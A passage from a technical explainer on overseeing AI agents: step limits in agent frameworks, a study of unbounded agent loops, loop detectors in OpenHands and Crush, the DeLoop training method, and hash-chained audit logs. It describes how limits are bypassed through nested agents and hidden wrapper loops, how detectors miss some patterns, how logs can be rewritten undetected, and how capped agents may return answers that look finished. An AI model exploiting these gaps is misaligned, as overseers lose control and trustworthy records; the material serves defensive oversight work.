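| OpenAI Agents SDK | `max_turns` | Steps | 10 | Error, or an answer the developer has prepared |
| CrewAI | `max_iter` | One agent's iterations on one task | 20 or 25 | The agent must give its best answer |

A LangGraph program consists of nodes, and a super-step is a round in which one node runs or several run in parallel. Despite its name, the recursion limit counts super-steps, not levels of nesting. The Python default has been 10,007 since version 1.1.4, according to LangChain, while LangChain's *Graph API overview* for JavaScript gives 25. Under these defaults, the same agent design can run for about 400 times as many super-steps in Python as in JavaScript.

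LangChain's `createAgent` function builds a LangGraph graph, so the recursion limit applies to its agents too. The developer nirgi, in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, asked why a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls had stayed under a limit of 50. Another user, who had read the source code, explained that each model call takes one super-step and that all the tool calls in a batch share one. Developers can also add hooks, pieces of their own code that run before or after each model call, and some kinds of hook take a super-step of their own. If an agent makes *N* model calls, with *h* such hooks around each call and *a* hooks that run once per run, the number of super-steps is

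*S* = *N*(2 + *h*) + *a*.

Without hooks, the JavaScript default limit of 25 super-steps allows 12 model calls. Adding one hook before each model call, perhaps for logging, reduces this to eight. The limit also does little to restrict an agent's external actions, since a single super-step can contain any number of tool calls. Capping those requires LangChain's separate limit on tool calls. LangChain's older agent software, AgentExecutor, has its own step limit, `max_iterations`, and LangChain warns that disabling it can cause an infinite loop.

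The OpenAI Agents SDK, a programming kit for agents, applies its limit to passes through the agent's loop. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, if one agent hands the task to another, the same loop continues with the new agent, so the limit covers both. The default limit in version 0.6.0 is 10, according to Tessl's reference for the kit.

CrewAI's documentation gives two different default limits on an agent's iterations, 20 on the *Agents* page and 25 on the *Customize Agents* page. A developer who depends on the limit should set it explicitly.

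### What happens to unfinished work

When a LangGraph run exceeds its limit, it raises an error and doesn't return the agent's partial output. If the developer has set LangGraph to save the state after each super-step, they can recover that output and resume the run from the saved state with a higher limit. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes a counter of remaining steps, which lets an agent return its partial result before the error occurs.

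The OpenAI kit also raises an error at the limit by default. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user reports that they couldn't retrieve the last tool result, although the agent had apparently done some of the work. According to Tessl, the kit's errors include a field for details of the run. Developers can instead supply a function that returns a fixed answer, such as a message that the agent couldn't finish.

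CrewAI's approach is more convenient for the user but harder to oversee. An agent that reaches its limit gives its best answer, which the user may mistake for the result of completed work. The operator should log why each run stopped so that these answers can be distinguished from those of completed runs.

None of these methods undoes what the tools have already done. Suppose an agent must back up a database, delete it and restore it on a new server, but the step limit ends the run after the deletion. The company then has a backup but no working database. Resuming the run would complete the move, but if the operator restarts the task from the beginning, the agent may find nothing to back up, or overwrite the good backup with an empty one.

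### How cost grows with the number of steps

A harness sends the transcript to the model again at every step, so each step costs more than the previous one. If the first call has 2,000 input tokens and each later step adds 1,000, the total input after *n* steps is

*T*(*n*) = 2,000*n* + 1,000 · *n*(*n* − 1)/2 = 500*n*² + 1,500*n*.

A run of 25 steps uses 350,000 input tokens, and a run of 50 steps uses 1,325,000, so doubling the limit multiplies the worst case by almost 3.8. A loop that begins halfway through the longer run and continues to the limit uses 975,000 of those tokens. Providers often charge less for the part of a prompt that repeats an earlier one, but the token count stays the same.

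The model's context window, the longest prompt it accepts, can end a run before the step limit does. With a window of 200,000 tokens, the agent in this example could take 199 steps and would use about 20 million input tokens in total. But by default CrewAI summarizes the history when it grows too long, so a looping agent can continue after filling the window.

Agents that start other agents can also exceed a step limit without breaking it. Suppose each agent has a limit of 10 steps and can start one further agent at every step. With three levels of agents, the run can take

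10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 steps.

No agent has taken more than 10 steps. If the model can start three agents in one step by batching its calls, the total rises to 10 + 300 + 9,000 = 9,310 steps. Without a nesting limit, the total has no maximum. Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* describes a nesting limit in a product for building web applications. The application's owner sets a maximum depth for workflows that schedule themselves or each other, and Bubble terminates any workflow beyond it. CrewAI avoids the problem by default because its agents can't delegate work unless the developer allows it.

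Even with a nesting limit, the worst-case number of steps multiplies at every level. A single step budget for the whole run is safer. Each step by any agent lowers the same counter, and all agents stop when it reaches zero.

### Scanning source code for loops without a limit

A limit can also be in the wrong place. Suppose a program has one agent write a report and another evaluate it, and restarts the writer whenever the evaluator rejects the draft. If the writer has a limit of 10 steps, every new attempt gets another 10. The limit works as documented, but it doesn't cover the loop between the writer and the evaluator.

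Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched published source code for infinite agentic loops. They define these as failures in which a feedback path keeps triggering costly actions or adding to the agent's stored state without an effective limit. A feedback path is a route by which the result of one action leads the program back to the same action. The loop may well end by itself, for instance when the model gives a usable answer, but nothing in the program guarantees that it will.

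Their tool, IAL-Scan, doesn't run the agents. It analyzes their Python code as follows:

1. It extracts the loops, model calls, tool calls, changes to stored data, exits and limits from the code, and translates the vocabulary of eight frameworks into a common one.
2. It draws a graph with the loops, costly calls and data changes as nodes. The links show which part can lead to which, including links that exist only in a framework's settings.
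3. It searches for groups of nodes in which a path leads from every node to every other, because a program can circulate in such a group. It leaves exits out of this search.
4. It discards groups that an agent can't reach or that look harmless, such as a loop that reads the pages of a list.
5. It determines what decides whether each remaining loop continues: a fixed condition, the model's output, a tool's result, an error or something outside the program.
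6. It checks whether a limit applies to that decision or to a part of the program that contains the whole loop.

A search for the name of a limit would pass the report-writing program because the number 10 appears in its code. IAL-Scan's last step would reject the program because that limit covers only the inner agent. A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, then reviews the remaining candidates and can remove any it classifies as false alarms.

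### The loop in bisheng

Hou and colleagues illustrate the fault with bisheng, an open-source project. The loop is in a wrapper, code that the rest of the program uses to call models from the company Moonshot.

1. The wrapper sends the message history to the model.
2. The model returns a message and a value named `finish_reason`, which gives the reason it stopped writing.
3. If the model has asked for a web search, the wrapper adds the request and a tool message to the history.
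4. If `finish_reason` is "tool_calls" or missing, the wrapper returns to the first step. Otherwise it returns the answer.

The loop has an exit, but whether the program reaches it depends on the model's output. If the model outputs another search request each time, the loop continues and the history grows with every pass. IAL-Scan records the exit but doesn't count it as a limit. A counter that ended the loop after, for example, ten searches would fix the fault.

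Another path in the published code looks worse. If the model calls only some other tool, the wrapper stops processing the tool calls but doesn't end the outer loop. The history hasn't changed, so the wrapper sends the model the same messages again, though the model's output may differ the second time.

The loop's location also matters to an overseer. An agent that uses this wrapper appears to make one model call, even if the wrapper contacts the model fifty times, so a step limit in the surrounding harness would count one step.

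The step limit may similarly fail to stop a loop in ai-virtual-assistant, an NVIDIA example application. If the model returns an empty answer, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the history and tries again, with no maximum number of attempts. The function is written like a LangGraph node. If LangGraph runs it as one, all the attempts happen within a single super-step, so the recursion limit never stops them.

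### What the scan found

Hou and colleagues collected 6,549 public Python projects with at least one star on GitHub, excluding tutorials and the frameworks themselves. IAL-Scan found 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model reduced these to 74 reports. Two of the researchers examined each report independently and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, so 91.9% of the reports were correct. The other six loops had an effective limit that the scanner did not recognize, for example because the counter was outside the loop.

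| Pattern | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 |
| Workflow loops without an effective limit | 9 |
| Messages that restart the agent without a limit | 7 |
| Delegation, evaluation or repeated runs of an agent | 5 |

Retries were the largest group. LiteRAG, another open-source project, keeps requesting a plan from a model until it can parse the reply, and ignores the parsing errors. It also starts again if it rejects the plan. If the model keeps making the same formatting mistake, LiteRAG will keep sending requests. An outsider could exploit such a loop by submitting a document or task that reliably leads to an unusable reply, and the operator would pay for the calls.

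Hou and colleagues list a missing strong limit as a cause of all 68 failures, which follows from their definition. The other causes overlap and are more informative. A tool's result controlled the retries in 28 cases, the model's output controlled when the loop ended in 26, and the loop had no exit in 23.

"Confirmed" here means the researchers found no effective limit when they read the code. The study doesn't report running the projects to trigger the loops. Its impact figures, such as 65 failures that could exhaust an API budget, describe possible consequences.

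The researchers looked for failures that IAL-Scan had missed by giving the 264 projects to two other methods based on GPT-5.5. One was the Codex programming agent, and the other read the files one at a time. Together they flagged 239 places that IAL-Scan had not reported. Seven were real failures, so IAL-Scan had found 68 of the 75 known failures in these projects, or 91%. The true share could be lower because both methods worked under tight limits. Codex ran out of time or hit an error in 75 projects, and the other method read only about a third of the files, many of them only partly.

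The language model used for filtering may also have missed real failures. When the researchers repeated the whole analysis twice, the candidates stayed the same, but the model kept only 64 and then 60 of the 68 confirmed failures. The researchers count the 266 candidates that the model discarded in the main run as false alarms. However, they describe manually reviewing only the 74 reports and the places flagged by the other two methods, so some real failures may remain among the discarded candidates.

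### What the low count means

The 47 affected projects are 0.7% of the collection. This is some evidence that developers who use these frameworks seldom publish an agent with a plainly unlimited loop. It is weaker evidence about the 6,285 projects in which IAL-Scan found no candidate, because the researchers did not apply the other two methods there. IAL-Scan also has difficulty with unusually written stopping rules, and it can't analyze other programming languages or frameworks. Private company software may contain such loops more or less often than public projects do.

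The figure provides little information about how often agents get stuck, because Hou and colleagues deliberately leave out repetition without progress when it can't be detected from the code alone. An agent with an effective limit of 50 steps can use all 50 looking for the same missing file, and the scan would correctly classify its code as limited. The study cites a LangGraph user's complaint about an agent that looped until it reached the recursion limit as part of its evidence that loops happen in practice.

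IAL-Scan can also count a framework's default limit as effective, however high it is. Yet 23 of the confirmed failures are in LangGraph projects, which always have a default limit. Loops inside a single node could explain some of them. But a loop that runs through several nodes would eventually reach the recursion limit, and the study doesn't explain why it would then count as unlimited. The difference between a high limit and no limit may matter little to an operator, since 10,007 super-steps allow about 5,000 model calls.

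### Why the right number is hard to choose

A low step limit interrupts long but legitimate work. An agent that checks a two-hour backup once a minute needs about 120 model calls, ten times as many as LangGraph's JavaScript default allows. A limit high enough for that work also lets an agent repeat a search for a nonexistent file just as many times.

The error at the limit doesn't show whether the agent was stuck in a loop or needed more steps for a complex task. LangChain advises developers who didn't expect many iterations to look for an infinite loop, but adds that complex graphs can reach the default limit naturally and shows how to raise it to 1,000 for them. With the token counts used above, going from 25 super-steps to 1,000 raises the worst case from 90,000 input tokens to about 126 million, if the model accepts prompts of 500,000 tokens. A developer who mistakes a loop for a complex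 task could therefore pay about 1,400 times as much for the next failure.

The user who answered nirgi recommends two limits. The developer caps model and tool calls according to what the product needs, and sets the recursion limit at five to ten times the longest expected run to protect against faults in the program. The lower cap can end the run in an orderly way and preserve the partial result. Choosing that cap still requires an estimate of how long the work should take, which nobody may know in advance for an open-ended task such as repairing a large program. To stop a stuck agent early without interrupting a slow one, the harness has to compare the agent's actions and their results during the run.

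## Detecting repeated actions during a run: OpenHands, Crush and DeLoop

A loop detector is the part of the harness that compares an agent's recent actions during a run. Its developer has to decide when two calls count as the same and how many matching calls indicate a loop. The programming agents OpenHands and Crush make these choices differently, and each misses loops that the other would find. In *DeLoop* (October 2026), Chen, Singh and colleagues measured how often agents repeat themselves and trained models to do it less.

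### Five patterns in OpenHands

The stuck detector in OpenHands is on by default and looks for five patterns. The table lists the documented thresholds alongside the conditions in an earlier version's source code.

| Pattern | Documented threshold | Condition in the earlier code |
|---|---|---|
| Same action, same result | 4 times | The last four actions match, and so do the last four results |
| Same action, error each time | 3 times | The last three actions match and all three results are errors |
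| Agent messages without progress | 3 messages | The last three messages are identical, with no tool result between them |
| Alternation between two action-result pairs | 6 "cycles" | The last six steps alternate |
| Repeated context-window errors | None given | At least ten condensations, including two in a row among the last ten |

The "6" in the fourth row could mean six cycles or six actions. If a cycle is one action followed by the other, six cycles make 12 actions. The earlier code counts actions. It checks that the first, third and fifth of the last six actions match, and that the second, fourth and sixth match, so the alarm comes after three cycles. OpenHands' reference for the current software kit describes the thresholds as numbers of repetitions, which fits either reading. An operator who depends on the number can test it with a scripted agent, as OpenHands' own example does for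 the first pattern by having an agent list the files in a folder five times.

A condensation replaces old history with a summary, as compaction does in Codex. If the prompt is still too long afterwards, the harness may condense repeatedly without the agent doing anything. A comment in the earlier code describes this as repeated condensations with no other events between them, but the test is looser. Once a run has had ten condensations, two in a row among the last ten are enough to trigger it, even if the agent worked normally between the others.

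The current detector compares actions by tool name, content and "thought", the text the model generates to explain its call. It ignores event identifiers, timestamps and usage figures. Including the thought can hide a loop. If a model issues the same command twice, first with the thought "Let me check the folder" and then with "I'll look again", the detector treats the actions as different and doesn't increase its count of repeats.

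The earlier code had the opposite weakness with shell commands, because it treated two results as equal if the command and the exit code (a number a program returns when it ends, usually 0 for success) matched, even if their output differed. Four identical status checks that showed a backup at 10%, 40%, 70% and 90% would have counted as a loop. According to its documentation, OpenHands now compares the content of the results.

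The detector also ignores everything before the user's last message. Agent Camp's *OpenHands 源码剖析*, a Chinese walkthrough of the newer code, explains that a new message may change the task, so earlier repeats no longer show that the agent is stuck. When the detector finds a pattern, the harness can end the run with the status "stuck", distinct from "finished" and "error". An overseer can then tell a detected loop from a completed task without reading the transcript.

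In November 2025, the developer CLFutureX proposed changing the detector to handle models that issue several calls in one step. The detector compared single actions, so a model that kept repeating a batch of three different calls would match none of its patterns. A project collaborator, enyst, replied that they could hardly remember a report of such a loop and asked for a log of a real one. They added that the existing rules and thresholds came "purely from experience" and that leading models hardly got stuck anymore.

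### Why Crush misses strict alternation

Crush, a command-line programming agent, detects loops by counting repeats in its last ten steps. This description is based on a fork's copy of *loop_detection.go*, the file that contains the rule. For each step, the program combines the name, input and output of every tool call and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical data and almost certainly different otherwise. It reports a loop if any hash occurs more than five times in the ten steps. With fewer than ten steps, it reports nothing.

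Suppose an agent alternates between searching for a file (A) and listing the folder (B), and each action returns the same result every time. Any ten consecutive steps contain five As and five Bs. The code checks for more than five identical steps, so it never detects this loop.

If an agent cycles through *k* different steps, the most frequent one occurs 10/*k* (rounded up) times in the window. That is 10 times for *k* = 1, 5 for *k* = 2 and 4 for *k* = 3. Lowering the threshold by one would catch the alternation between two calls but still miss a cycle of three.

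Counting in a window also has an advantage, because the repeats don't have to be consecutive or regular. This table applies both rules to four invented loops. Each loop begins at the start of a run and makes one call per step, and a given call always returns the same result.

| Loop | OpenHands (earlier code) | Crush |
|---|---|---|
| A A A A … | 4th call | 10th call |
| A B A B … | 6th call | Never |
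| A A B A A B … | Never | 10th call |
| A B C A B C … | Never | Never |

Crush detects a loop after only six identical calls in a row if the agent has already taken ten other steps. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection*, a guide to a similar feature in another agent kit, describes a detector with lower thresholds, which fires at the third identical call in a row or the fourth call of an A-B-A-B sequence.

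### Polling and other false alarms

Low thresholds catch loops early but interrupt agents that are waiting for something. The agent in the first section, for example, starts a long backup and checks it ten times, getting "in progress" nine times and then "finished". OpenHands' rule fires at the fourth check. If starting the backup was the agent's first step, Crush's rule fires at the ninth, one check before the agent would have seen "finished". Vstorm's documented rule compares only the tool and its arguments, so it fires at the third check even if the answers differ.

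Repeated tests can cause the same problem. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, offers a detector that keeps a count for each tool. The count rises when the model sends the same inputs again after receiving a result. Five identical calls in one step add only one to the count, which is sensible because the model hadn't yet received any of the results. But calls to other tools in between don't reset the count. An agent that changes a program and runs the same test command after every change would therefore raise the count each time, although each run tests a different version of the program.

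A detector can also be right to flag a run that looks like harmless waiting. In *Bug*, a post on Google's forum for AI developers, a user describes an agent that ran a command in the background and then asked for its status. The command had finished, and the user could see its output in the terminal, but the status tool kept returning "RUNNING". The agent polled until the user canceled the run. Its calls and results would have been the same if the command had still been running. A harness needs other evidence to distinguish the two cases, such as the operating system's list of running programs or the usual duration of the command.

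### Making the comparison less literal

Exact comparison misses repeated actions when an irrelevant detail changes. If the model adds a new timestamp or a random request number to every call, no two calls are the same. The results can also differ. If a test program prints "finished in 2.31 seconds" on one run and "finished in 2.34 seconds" on the next, Crush computes two different hashes, even though both runs failed in the same way.

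One fix is to normalize the arguments, or remove differences that don't matter, before comparing them. Chen and colleagues ignore whitespace and the order of arguments. OpenRouter lets a developer choose which fields to compare, such as the command and the folder it runs in, and leave out the timestamp. Only someone who knows the tool can choose these fields. If the developer leaves out the page number, an agent that reads pages 1, 2 and 3 of a document appears to be making the same call three times.

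Comparing results helps with polling if the tool reports progress. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes a separate check that looks for repeated calls to known polling tools with no change of state. This check can detect progress when a status tool returns a changing percentage, such as "in progress, 40%", but not when it returns only "in progress" each time.

A harness could also compare the meanings of messages or calls. A language model can turn each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The harness would treat two messages or calls as the same if their embeddings were close enough. This would catch an agent that keeps stating the same plan in different words, which OpenRouter's exact comparison misses.

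Similarity between tool calls, though, is a poor sign of trouble. Chen and colleagues counted near-duplicate calls, meaning calls to the same tool with different arguments where either the result was identical or the arguments differed only slightly. With the small model Qwen3-8B, near-duplicates occurred in 75.7% of tasks and were more common in solved tasks than in failed ones. An agent that searches a grid row by row, for example, has to make many similar calls. A detector that counted every near-duplicate would interrupt most runs, and it would interrupt successful runs more often than failed ones.

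A detector can measure progress instead of comparing calls. AutoControl's *Stuck-Loop Guard (Agent Loop Progress Detection)* describes a detector for agents that operate a computer's screen. Among other patterns, it looks for a screen that never changes by comparing fingerprints of the screenshots. A visible clock could defeat this check by changing the screenshot every minute, even if the agent achieved nothing. Cloudflare's *Durable recovery*, a guide to recovering interrupted agent runs, describes a limit of ten recovery attempts, with the count restarting whenever the run makes progress. It also describes a limit of five minutes without progress, which would suit an agent that writes text continuously better than one that waits two hours for a backup that produces no output.

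### Warning, blocking and stopping

The right response to an alarm can limit the damage if the alarm is false. AutoControl has separate thresholds for a warning and a critical alarm, set to 8 and 15 in its example. The harness can remind the model at the first threshold and end the run at the second. OpenClaw's default thresholds are 10 for a warning, 20 for a block and 30 for a general stop when nothing progresses. OpenRouter can record a repeat, block the call, give the next step to a stronger model, or stop the run.

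OpenRouter warns that if a developer sets a threshold for blocking but none for stopping, the model can keep requesting the blocked call until some other limit ends the run. Blocking is also risky for status checks. The blocker that Chen and colleagues tested refuses any call identical to an earlier one and returns the earlier result with a warning. An agent that checked on its backup again would keep getting "in progress", even after the backup had finished.

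Stopping lets a person decide what to do next, but OpenHands and OpenRouter treat that decision differently. In OpenHands, a message from the user restarts the count, so an agent told to "continue" can repeat the same call three more times before the fourth triggers the detector. OpenRouter clears the stop but keeps the count, so it catches a model that goes straight back to the same call. OpenHands' approach is better when the user has just repaired the tool, while OpenRouter's is better when the user typed "continue" without looking.

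OpenClaw and OpenRouter both leave loop detection off by default. OpenClaw does so because strict settings can block legitimate repeated calls, and it recommends turning detection on only where needed. This default avoids false alarms in work the developers didn't foresee, but users who don't know about the setting have only the fixed caps to protect them from a loop. As with AWS's order rules, an operator can start in log-only mode and check how many flagged runs were really stuck.

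### How often agents repeat themselves

Chen and colleagues define a repeat formally. Let *a*ₜ be the tool call at step *t* and *o*ₜ its result, and let κ be the function that removes differences in whitespace and argument order. The signature of the step is

*x*ₜ = (κ(*a*ₜ), *o*ₜ),

and the step is a repeat if *x*ₜ = *x*ᵢ for some earlier step *i*. They call a run looping if it contains at least one repeat. This is a much lower bar than four identical calls in a row, and a single unnecessary check meets it.

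They tested agents on CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that agents solve through tool calls. In one task, the agent must count groups of connected servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server, gets the position (3, 0), and repeats the search twice without marking that server as visited, so the result can't change.

The table gives the percentage of 300 tasks in which each model made at least one repeat. In the runs for the last column, the harness replaced older history with a summary whenever the history became too long.

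| Model | Full history | Summarized history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 34.3 |

The last column is a poor guide to deployed agents. Because the tasks were short, the harness summarized the agent's history at 4,096 tokens for the Qwen and Llama models and at 1,400 for Gemini. An agent with a context window of 200,000 tokens can keep far more of its history. The first column doesn't have this problem, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still repeated itself there in about a fifth of tasks. This doesn't contradict enyst's remark about leading models, because many of those runs may contain only one or two repeats, which OpenHands would never flag.

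To find out why summaries matter, the researchers took 300 points in Qwen3-8B's runs and asked the model for its next action with and without the record of its latest completed call. It repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Even when the summary included a list of past calls, between 52.0% and 62.7% of runs still contained a repeat, and the model often didn't use the information it had.

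Repetition also occurs outside CodeGym. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 web research questions, the untrained Qwen3-8B repeated itself in 22.4% of runs. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it averaged 16.6 unproductive duplicate calls per task. AgentBench had already found in 2024 that agents exceeded their task limits mainly because they repeated earlier content, and MAST, the 2025 classification of failures in multi-agent systems, included a category for step repetition.

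### Repeats and failed tasks

Runs with a repeat failed more often than runs without one in all six Qwen and Gemini models that Chen and colleagues compared under summarization. The average failure rates were 59.5% with a repeat and 33.4% without. The difference was largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rates were 47.6% and 11.7%.

The repeats may not have caused the failures. A hard task makes a run longer, and a longer run has more chances to include a repeat, so difficulty alone could produce part of the difference. The paper also reports that, with the full history, the odds that Qwen3-8B failed were 1.62 times as high in tasks with an exact repeat as in tasks without one. They were 2.00 times as high in tasks where the model repeated a call and got a new result. A call that brings new information isn't wasted, so its stronger link with failure probably reflects the difficulty of the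 task.

Qwen3-8B's looping runs contained 6.5 repeats on average, each of which used a model call and a tool call without returning anything new. On tasks with a fixed number of steps, repeats also leave fewer steps for useful work.

### Turning a repeat into a training example

DeLoop uses the agent's own repeats to train the model, without anyone having to judge the runs. It works like this:

1. The agent attempts a set of training tasks, and a program marks every repeat.
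2. For each repeat, the program finds the first later action in the same run that is neither a repeat nor the same call. If there is none, it makes no example.
3. It stores the history before the repeat, with the repeated action as the rejected choice and the later action as the preferred one.
4. The developers train the model to favor the preferred action after that history.

In the server task, the rejected action is the second search for an unvisited server, and the preferred action marks the server at (3, 0) as visited. The agent may still fail the task later. Of the 8,000 examples for Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from failed runs.

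The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which works on pairs of better and worse answers. Let *x* be the history, *y*⁺ the preferred action and *y*⁻ the rejected one. Let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model in training gives to an action, and π₀(*y* | *x*) the probability that the original model gave to it. Training then minimizes

*L* = −log σ( β log[π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log[π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)] ).

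The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The parameter β, set to 0.05, controls how strongly the loss depends on the difference between the two terms. The loss falls when the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the original model.

Both actions in each training pair matter. When the developers trained the model only to imitate the preferred actions, 37.7% of runs still contained a repeat, compared with 6.1% for DeLoop. In a smaller test, training on pairs of random actions from the agent's runs didn't reduce repeats. The rate was 69.5% after long training, slightly above the untrained model's 66.1%.

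### Results against other methods

The table compares methods for Qwen3-8B on CodeGym. All except the first used summarized history. The blocker's rate includes repeated calls that the agent requested but the harness blocked.

| Method | Runs with a repeat (%) | Tasks solved (%) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no training | 29.0 | 31.7 | 12.23 |
| Summarized history, no training | 57.3 | 25.1 | 15.00 |
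| Block exact duplicates | 46.7 | 25.3 | 14.71 |
| Remind the model when stuck | 58.7 | 23.7 | 14.85 |
| Have the model criticize itself when stuck | 55.3 | 24.3 | 14.62 |
| End the run when stuck | 57.3 | 21.7 | 13.08 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for repeats | 15.0 | 24.7 | 6.39 |
| DeLoop | 6.1 | 25.9 | 4.67 |
| DeLoop with examples from other kinds of task | 10.1 | 30.3 | 5.94 |

None of the four responses during a run noticeably increased the number of tasks solved. Ending the run saved about two steps per task and may have prevented a few successes, though the difference of 3.4 percentage points is about ten tasks in a single test. Blocking changed which tool calls ran but hardly affected which ones the model requested. Qwen3-8B requested a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker, compared with 69.8% without it. The model still had to generate every blocked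 call, so blocking saved no tokens.

DeLoop sharply cut repeats and steps, but the small model solved about as many tasks as before. It still solved fewer than the untrained model did with its full history, so an operator who can keep the full history gains more by doing so. Larger models improved more. With summarized history, Qwen3-14B solved 52.3% of tasks, up from 45.1%, and Qwen3-32B solved 44.8%, up from 37.7%.

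A low repeat rate can also mean that the agent does very little. Chen and colleagues express this as a limit. If each action after the first summary has a probability of at least δ of being a repeat, and the agent averages at most ε repeats per task, then it can average at most ε/δ actions per task after that summary. With δ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, the limit is two actions. An agent can take more actions without making more repeats only by getting better at recognizing what it has already done.

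DeLoop seems to do some of both. At points where the untrained model had looped in earlier runs, the model submitted a final answer in 3.6% of cases before training and 24.0% after. It chose the recorded way out of the loop in about a fifth of cases both before and after training. When the developers raised the learning rate, repeats fell to 0.7% of runs, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3% of tasks.

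Answering sooner explains only part of the reduction. Among runs that reached steps six to ten, the share of those steps that were repeats fell from 22.3% to 4.1%. On the 164 tasks that the trained model usually answered within four steps, the trained and untrained models both solved 30.1%. The untrained model took 13 steps on average on those tasks, and most of the extra steps achieved nothing.

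### Whether training makes detectors unnecessary

Training a model to repeat itself less means fewer alarms, but the model still needs monitoring. DeLoop's effect depends on the kind of task. The version with examples from other tasks still repeated itself in 40.9% of runs on AppWorld, which simulates everyday applications, and in 83.5% on ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments. It also solved slightly fewer tasks than the untrained model on both. However, the untrained model succeeded in only 7.0% of runs on AppWorld and 3.5% on ScienceWorld, so the success rates provide little evidence of whether DeLoop helps or hurts a model's ability to solve these tasks.

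The two approaches also work well together. With DeLoop and the blocker, Qwen3-8B carried out a repeated call in 1.3% of CodeGym tasks and solved 27.7% of the tasks, although this was a single test. Training removes most of the requests that the blocker would otherwise refuse, and the blocker catches the rest.

Many operators use a commercial model that they can't retrain. Those who can retrain theirs will still see loops that the model's habits don't cause, such as repeated checks of a status tool that never reports completion. A detector in the harness can stop such a run, and the overseer can use its alarm to find the problem. If a model retrained to avoid loops gave up after two checks, the transcript would be short and orderly, and the backup might be unfinished.

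Training can also discourage repetition that an agent needs. Chen and colleagues looked at points where repeating a call was reasonable because it had earlier returned a different result. The untrained model repeated the call in 51.7% of samples and the DeLoop model in 36.1%. The method is even less suited to tasks that involve waiting, because it defines two identical "in progress" answers as a repeat. If developers collected training pairs from agents that monitor backups, the second status check would become a rejected action, and the model would learn to stop checking too soon.

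## Hash-chained logs: detecting altered, reordered and missing entries

Loop detectors, order checkers and searches for stale reads rely on an unaltered log. After an expensive mistake, the company that runs the agent may have a motive to change the log, and an intruder on the agent's machine may want to hide what they did. An ordinary counter like Claude Code's gives little protection, because anyone who can delete an entry can also renumber the rest. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It protects the log's integrity (the entries are unaltered) but not its completeness (no event is missing).

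### A chain of four entries

In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Hashes are the short fingerprints that Crush uses to compare tool calls. The hash function SHA-256 turns data of any length into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same output.

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent, allows or refuses each tool call, and adds every decision to a chain. Entry *i* contains its number, the previous entry's hash *h*ᵢ₋₁, its content *m*ᵢ and its own hash

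*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *m*ᵢ),

where H is SHA-256. The gateway writes the content in a fixed format before hashing it, so that the same content always gives the same bytes. The first entry uses an agreed starting value as its previous hash. Here is a short chain with invented four-character hashes.

| Number | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User verified | 0000 | 4c1a |
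| 2 | Back up database: allowed | 4c1a | 9e07 |
| 3 | Delete database: allowed | 9e07 | b352 |
| 4 | Send report: allowed | b352 | 71fd |

To verify the chain, a program starts at the first entry, recomputes each hash and compares it with the stored one. The verifier in aiAuthZ reports the first break it finds and whether it is a gap in the sequence numbers, an incorrect previous hash or an incorrect hash for the entry itself. The next table applies these checks to several kinds of tampering.

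| Change to the log | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Change "Delete" to "Copy" in entry 3 | Entry 3's own hash doesn't match its content |
| Make the same change and recompute entry 3's hash | Entry 4's previous hash doesn't match entry 3 |
| Delete entry 2 | Number 3 follows number 1 |
| Delete entry 2 and renumber the rest | The new entry 2 has 9e07 as its previous hash, but entry 1's hash is 4c1a |
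| Swap the contents of entries 2 and 3 | Entry 2's own hash doesn't match its content |
| Delete entry 4 | Nothing |
| Change entry 3 and recompute every hash from there on | Nothing |
| Write a new chain from the beginning | Nothing |

Computing the hashes requires no secret, so anyone with full control of the log can produce a valid chain for a false history. They could put the deletion before the backup, or leave the deletion out, and every hash would still match.

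### Keeping the latest hash out of the operator's reach

An auditor can detect such a rewrite with a copy of the latest hash that the operator can't change. Each hash depends on all the entries before it, so the latest one covers the whole history. Suppose the auditor received the hash 71fd when the log had four entries. If someone then deletes entry 4, the log's last hash is b352. If someone rewrites the chain, its fourth hash will almost certainly differ from 71fd. Kodathala suggests keeping the copy in storage that can't be overwritten, or in a transparency log, a public record that people can only add to. The gateway supplies the latest hash, but the operator has to arrange for the outside copy.

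A copy of the latest hash protects only the entries that came before it. If the operator saves one elsewhere every midnight and an intruder takes over the log at noon, the intruder can still rewrite that morning's entries. A copy in the same database as the log gives no protection, because the intruder can replace it along with the chain.

Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so personal data has to be deleted another way. Kodathala computes each entry's hash from a digest of the content instead of the stored, encrypted content. After the retention period, the gateway erases the encrypted content and keeps the rest of the entry, so the chain stays intact. An auditor can still verify that a decision took place and what it was, but can no longer read the tool's arguments.

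### How Agent Flight Recorder works

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a design for a recorder for disputes in which neither side trusts the other's log. For instance, one company's agent may delegate a task to another company's, and the companies may later disagree about who authorized the result.

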